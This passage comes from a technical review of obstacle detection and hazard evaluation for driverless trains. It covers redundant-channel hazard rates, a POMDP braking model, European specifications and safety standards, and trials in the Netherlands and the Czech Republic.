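hazard rate = (2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The target was 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous miss in about 1,100 years of continuous running. The paper justifies this target on the grounds that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. By these figures, the detector is almost 300 times better than the target requires, even with cameras alone.

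Nearly all of that margin comes from assuming independence. If all six channels missed the same one obstacle in 100,000, the hazard rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target. They might all miss a person in dark clothes half hidden by a bush, for example, because they all process camera images of the same scene. To show directly that joint misses are rare enough to meet the target, engineers would need to test about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

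Gleirscher and colleagues propose an indirect test instead. For each image, software identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test. Passing it would be weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because two channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both fail when the image is difficult. Under the paper's proposal, developers can also pair two differently trained networks instead of using a conventional channel, but networks with different designs often make similar errors.

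The paper also proposes a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. Engineers first group the images that the network classifies as obstacles, then sample pictures from a large database until every group has appeared at least once. With 100 equally common groups, this takes about 520 pictures on average. They then calculate how many more pictures they would need to find one further group of a given rarity, and keep sampling. If an unrecognised kind of obstacle makes up one picture in 10,000, finding it takes about 10,000 pictures on average. The method can reveal only obstacles that appear in the database.

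The calculation covers missed obstacles but not false alarms. Because any one channel can trigger braking, a train whose six channels each raised one false alarm a day would make about six unnecessary stops a day.

### Estimating risk from uncertain readings

A different design continually estimates the danger and uses that estimate to choose how hard to brake. *A POMDP-based approach for obstacle avoidance in autonomous trains* (Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is uncertain. The system assigns a probability to every possible situation and updates them all with each sensor reading.

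Suppose the system estimates a 1 per cent chance that something is on the track. Its camera then reports an object, as it does for 95 per cent of real objects and 2 per cent of clear tracks. This report raises the probability to about 32 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 96 per cent. Such a system could brake gently after the first report and harder after the second, whereas a simple threshold has to treat each report as true or false.

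Chelouati and colleagues' model distinguishes 144 situations, one for each combination of the values of five factors. It scores the risk of each situation as a weighted sum of those values.

| Factor | Values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | 0 (far) to 3 (critical) | 3 |
| Relative speed | 0 (moving away) to 2 (approaching quickly) | 2 |
| Type of obstacle | 0 (static object), 1 (moving object), 2 (train) | 2 |
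| Track | 0 (normal), 1 (slippery) | 1 |
| Brakes | 0 (normal), 1 (degraded) | 2 |

A score of 12 to 15 means high risk and 16 or more means critical risk. The train can keep its speed, use normal braking or use emergency braking. The model's reward penalises every action except emergency braking when the risk is critical, and every action except normal braking when it is high.

A person walking on the track, at critical distance from a train that is closing quickly, scores 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 if the track is dry and the brakes are good. The risk is therefore only "high", and the immediate reward is greater for normal braking than for an emergency stop. Another train in the same position scores 17, which is critical. The model also counts later rewards, so it might still choose the emergency brakes for the person, but its designers surely did not intend the reward to discourage that choice. They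 set the weights by their own judgement of what matters, though they note that historical data could be used instead.

In simulation, the system's estimated risk level matched the true level in 96.3 per cent of time steps. Both levels came from the same scoring formula, so the figure measures how accurate the estimate remains when sensors are noisy, not whether the formula ranks dangers correctly. Nothing in the model is learned from drivers or accidents, and it does not represent what a person knows or intends. It is still useful because, unlike the kernel, it includes slippery track and weak brakes in the danger rating and acts on doubtful evidence in proportion to its strength.

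### How the European specification divides the work

Most European development now follows the specification of R2DATO, a project of the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025) describes how the specification divides the driver's job among separate modules. A perception module gathers data about the surroundings, an automatic processing module reacts to incidents in place of the driver, and an automatic driving module controls traction and braking. A repository stores the route and the timetable.

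The processing module is mainly responsible for hazard evaluation. Its listed functions include controlling the horn and producing a "reflexive" and an "evaluated" reaction to an incident. Foreste and Viacava treat the horn as a safety function and assume that staff or sensors will test it daily. They list the module's specific reactions to dangerous situations as still needing clarification, so the specification does not yet settle how the module should judge hazards.

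The perception and processing modules are also hard to separate. A separate group was to analyse the safety of perception, although Foreste and Viacava warn that perception and processing "cannot be easily functionally split" from a safety perspective. If the processing module receives only "person, 1.2 metres from the rail", it cannot account for the fact that the person is staggering. Either the perception module has to report the staggering or the processing module needs access to the images, and in both cases somebody has to decide which details matter for danger.

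The analysis also found a problem in the driving module. The specification puts this module in the lowest safety class to keep it compatible with trains that have a driver. The analysts could not confirm that this class was sufficient for a train with nobody in the cab. They suggested adding independent safeguards or having the processing module supervise dangerous outputs. An earlier project had identified safety problems of this kind, but some remained because the designers and the safety analysts had hardly talked to each other.

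### What an authority would have to approve

Rail software standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with SIL-4 permitting the fewest dangerous failures. Train protection and interlocking are SIL-4. When Haxthausen and colleagues wrote, the software standard was EN 50128. According to an analysis they cite, the rail standards expressly forbade AI components above SIL-1. That restriction is a strong reason to keep trained models out of the kernel.

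EN 50716 replaced the older standard in 2023 but offers little guidance on AI. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that an annex describes the challenges of AI in general terms. Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the standard gives no guidance on when developers may use AI, how they should build it or how an authority should certify it.

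The usual software checks also work poorly on trained networks. Testers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because untested code may contain a fault. A network runs nearly the same code for every image, so one random picture can give almost full coverage. Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions and testing each one separately. This would make gaps easier to find, but the number of sets grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, ten kinds of object and five track layouts make 1,000 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent in each would take about 300 tests per combination, or 300,000 tests.

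Under Regulation 402/2013, developers can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. Foreste and Viacava used the European signalling specifications as a code of practice for speeding and for passing the end of a movement authority, since train protection controls both hazards whatever the automation does. They found no code written for driverless trains in complex surroundings. They also rejected metros as a reference system because metros operate so differently.

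Most other hazards needed a risk estimate. The regulation's targets are 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a function whose failure could directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ for one whose failure could directly kill a very small number. Independent safeguards can relax a target. If another system catches 99 out of 100 of a function's failures, the function can fail 100 times as often.

Developers are also discussing using the human driver as a reference system. Thomas and Conrad explain that the requirements for a machine depend heavily on how human performance is measured. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict requirements, while the estimate that drivers avoid only about 30 per cent of collisions in good visibility would lead to much looser ones. A German working group is drafting DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human performance for this purpose.

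The safe.trAIn project set its own target, which allows the detector to fail on at most 1 per cent of the occasions when it has to act. With two obstacles a day, as Gleirscher and colleagues assumed, a detector that only just met this target would miss one every 50 days. But the Serbian drivers surveyed by Rosić and colleagues reported a near miss with a person only about once in six years, and at that rate the detector would miss one person in about 600 years of driving. A railway can therefore tell little about safety from a target per obstacle until it knows how often its trains meet obstacles.

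### The safe.trAIn safety case

The safe.trAIn project produced an example safety case for certain functions of a driverless regional train and had it assessed. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the safety case addresses 22 known weaknesses of trained systems, using a method that Schnitzer and colleagues had developed. The developers assign each weakness to a stage of the train's development or operation and collect evidence at that stage.

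They identified ways to deal with 17 of the 22, using measurements, documents and expert reviews. To find problems that appear only in service, developers can test on dedicated track or run the detector in "shadow mode" on an ordinary train, where it processes real scenes while a driver stays in control. Shadow mode is a safe way to record rare hazards, but it is an open-loop test, so it cannot show how people near the track would have responded to the automated train's braking or horn.

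Four weaknesses remained unresolved. The team could not show that simulated images were close enough to real ones. It had no reliable way to find unusual cases within the train's operating conditions, or to recognise in service a scene unlike anything in the training data. The project did not address how to control the network's uncertainty. Methods exist for detecting when conditions have drifted from the training data, but nobody had applied them to this train.

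These gaps matter more for judging hazards than for finding objects. A person about to enter the track is an unusual case, so developers will probably have to simulate most examples. The remaining weakness is that the meaning of a category may change over time. Zeller and Schnitzer set this aside because humans will not evolve during the life of a train. That is reasonable for a detector, which has to recognise a human shape. But a learned evaluator would have to predict behaviour, which can change within a few years, for instance if more people wear headphones near the line.

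### A Dutch train with written danger zones

The most detailed public record of a driverless trial on an ordinary railway comes from the Netherlands. Between June and September 2025, Braakman and colleagues ran a converted passenger train at GoA4 between Hengelo and Enschede, an eight-kilometre line with a speed limit of 125 km/h. The train made 49 runs covering about 392 kilometres, without passengers and with a safety driver on board.

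A trained network searched stereo camera images for people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops. Hand-written rules then determined the response from each object's distance to the track.

| Position of the object | Response |
|---|---|
| On the track | Stop |
| Up to 0.5 m from the track | Stop |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m from the track | Slow down |
| Farther away | None |

The software stopped the train by moving the end of its movement authority to just before the obstacle. The train's driving software could then calculate a normal braking curve without needing the reason for the change. This fills the gap in ordinary signalling, which lets a train continue towards a person on the track. If an object came within 15 metres, the system applied the full service brake directly.

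The network did not distinguish children from adults, or track workers from other people, because the rules would have treated them all alike. The train often slowed down for people waiting near the platform edge, including some behind the safety line, although the drivers Müller and Schmidt interviewed had rated this kind of scene the least dangerous. On curves, the network also reported trains on neighbouring tracks as obstacles.

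Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles once the system was working, but in the initial phase of testing the safety driver had to intervene as the train approached obstacles. The deliberate tests comprised at least ten runs at 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, with a mannequin in an adult's reflective vest. Ten runs without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, and would not show whether the system could detect a child in dark clothes.

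The detector's range limited it more than its accuracy did. In static tests, the stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away. Allowing one second for the system to react, the train needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h, 247 metres from 80 km/h and, by the same calculation, about 580 metres from 125 km/h. If it were travelling at 125 km/h and first detected a person at 50 metres, it would hit them at about 123 km/h. German drivers detected people at a median of 240 metres by day. The trial therefore supports automatic obstacle detection for slow movements in a yard, but it still relied on the safety driver to watch for people on the main line.

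The project ran only in daylight and did not test degraded situations such as faulty infrastructure or emergencies. CAF, which built the train, says that another Dutch demonstration, at the De Vork depot and Groningen station, included tests in heavy rain and snow at night. The company reports that the train detected buffers, other trains, vehicles at level crossings and obstructions on the track, but gives no detection rates.

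### Trials with passengers and other services

In the Czech Republic, the signalling company AŽD has tested an automated railcar called EDITA on the line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. The railcar carries cameras, lidar and an infrared camera at each end. AŽD reported that EDITA had run 3,000 kilometres with passengers, still with a driver on board. The railcar has no passenger seats, but *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026) shows it running as part of a regular passenger train, so the passengers presumably sat in another vehicle.

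Railway Supply's *AŽD Praha expands its driverless rail project* reports that the train covered about 3,000 kilometres between April and early October 2025. It responded correctly to animals and to a road vehicle that ignored a signal at a level crossing. These encounters are valuable because nobody staged them, but the report does not say how many there were or whether the driver would have braked earlier. Even a perfect record over this distance would be compatible with one serious failure every 1,000 kilometres. A trial of this size can reveal equipment faults and show that the parts work together, but it cannot establish how often the train would miss a person.

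AŽD also avoids the range problem in places where hazards are predictable by installing sensors there. A sensor beside a level crossing monitors the whole danger zone and detects an obstacle in less than 0.6 seconds. The signalling system then imposes a limit of 10 km/h before the crossing. Kampík says this can allow intervention up to 12 seconds earlier than traditional systems. A train at 80 km/h travels about 270 metres in that time. The response is a simple written rule, and it works because the sensor can detect an obstacle while the train is still far away. Covering every metre of an open line this way would be much harder.

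R2DATO used the same Czech line to test whether automation modules from several manufacturers work together. Gurnik and colleagues planned scenarios with obstacles, remote driving and equipment failures for early 2026. In April 2026 Kampík reported that the partners had completed the trials successfully, but gave no figures on detection or braking. According to Europe's Rail, the line demonstration is one of eight in the project. In Italy, FS News reports a demonstration at San Donato on 17 March 2026, in which a hybrid train with GoA4 components combined obstacle detection with supervised braking. Because this took place in a controlled environment, it tested whether the equipment worked more than how well it evaluated hazards.

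AŽD wants to turn a second line, from Čížkovice to Obrnice, into a fully autonomous regional railway by 2030. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless heavy freight trains on a far larger scale since 2019, after ten years of development. Its network in Western Australia covers about 1,500 kilometres. This is strong evidence that driverless operation can work over long distances outside a metro. But ore trains do not pass crowded platforms, and Haxthausen and colleagues regard busy lines through towns and countryside as the remaining challenge.
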